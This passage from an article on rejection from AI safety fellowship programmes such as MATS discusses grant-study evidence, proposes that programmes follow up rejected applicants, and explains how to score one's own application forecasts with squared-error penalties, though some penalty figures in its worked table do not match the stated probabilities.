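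In Stavropoulou and Viney's British data, people who won awards later raised more research money than people rejected at the last stage, but overall they didn't publish significantly more or receive significantly more citations. Women who won awards did receive more citations than women who missed out. The grant studies suggest that reviewers predict poorly which applicants near the funding cutoff will do better research.

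These applicants were trained scientists, most with years of publications, and a grant pays for research in a way that a three-month fellowship doesn't. The results apply best to someone on a MATS waiting list. They are no reason for someone rejected at stage 1 to feel reassured, because that person doesn't resemble the applicants near the cutoff.

AI safety programmes could produce their own evidence by following up the applicants they reject. An evaluation specialist audited 17 programmes in 2026, including MATS, SPAR, ERA and Astra, and found that none had published a follow-up of rejected applicants or of any other comparison group. Most claims about what a programme achieved are based on asking the people who attended.

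The proposed audit would check how many people on each side of the acceptance cutoff work full-time on AI safety 18 months later. Programmes already hold the scores, and public profiles would supply most of the outcomes. The main difficulty is that cohorts are small, so several programmes would have to pool their data. One commenter who has selected participants objected that a programme may exist mainly for its best few people, whom a comparison at the cutoff leaves out. That matters to funders, but applicants who were narrowly rejected want to know what happens at the cutoff.

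A small study can follow up rejected applicants. *Impact of the KL2/Catalyst Medical Research Investigator Training (CMeRIT) Program* followed up people whom a medical research training programme had turned down. Of those who stayed in that kind of research, 58% later won funding from the National Institutes of Health, compared with 72% of the programme's graduates. The two groups published at about the same rate. If MATS found something similar, it could include the result in its rejection letters.

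### Forecasting the next application

Until then, learners can collect evidence about themselves by forecasting how far each application will get. The steps are simple:

1. Before applying, write down the chance of reaching each stage. Start from the programme's published rates and adjust them for specific reasons, such as a relevant paper or a second attempt.
2. Note which result would change the plan, and how. For example, "If I stop before stage 3 again, I'll ask a researcher to read my CV before I send it anywhere else."
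3. Apply.
4. When the decision comes, compare it with the forecast and write down what was surprising.
5. Finish a new piece of work before the next round, then forecast again.

A score keeps this honest. For each forecast, take the difference between the stated chance and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no, and square it. Lower is better. Suppose Jo applies to MATS, gets a work test and goes unranked. The base rates come from MATS's figures for summer 2026:

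| Stage | Jo's forecast | Base rate | Result | Jo's penalty | Base rate's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass stage 1 | 95% | 90% | Yes | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Reach stage 3 | 50% | 36% | Yes | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Get a work test or interview | 30% | 24% | Yes | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Get on a ranked list | 10% | 9% | No | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total | | | | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Jo's forecasts were more accurate than copying the base rates would have been, but still too pessimistic about the middle stages. Jo can learn more from this than from the rejection, and can now look at the work test, where the application ended, instead of changing the CV.

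One round proves little about calibration, and its four forecasts aren't independent, because nobody gets a work test without passing stage 1. Even over 20 independent forecasts at 50%, a perfectly calibrated person will usually see anywhere from 6 to 14 successes. Smaller forecasts, such as whether a workshop will accept a paper or a researcher will reply within a week, help fill the list between fellowship rounds.

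Once or twice a year, the learner can review the whole list. If results are repeatedly better than forecast, the learner is probably aiming too low and should try a harder programme. If they repeatedly fall short at the same stage, despite new work each time, the learner should ask someone who selects applicants at that stage about it directly. For instance, a learner who is always rejected at the streams' questions may have chosen the wrong streams, and a mentor in a neighbouring area could tell them so in one line.
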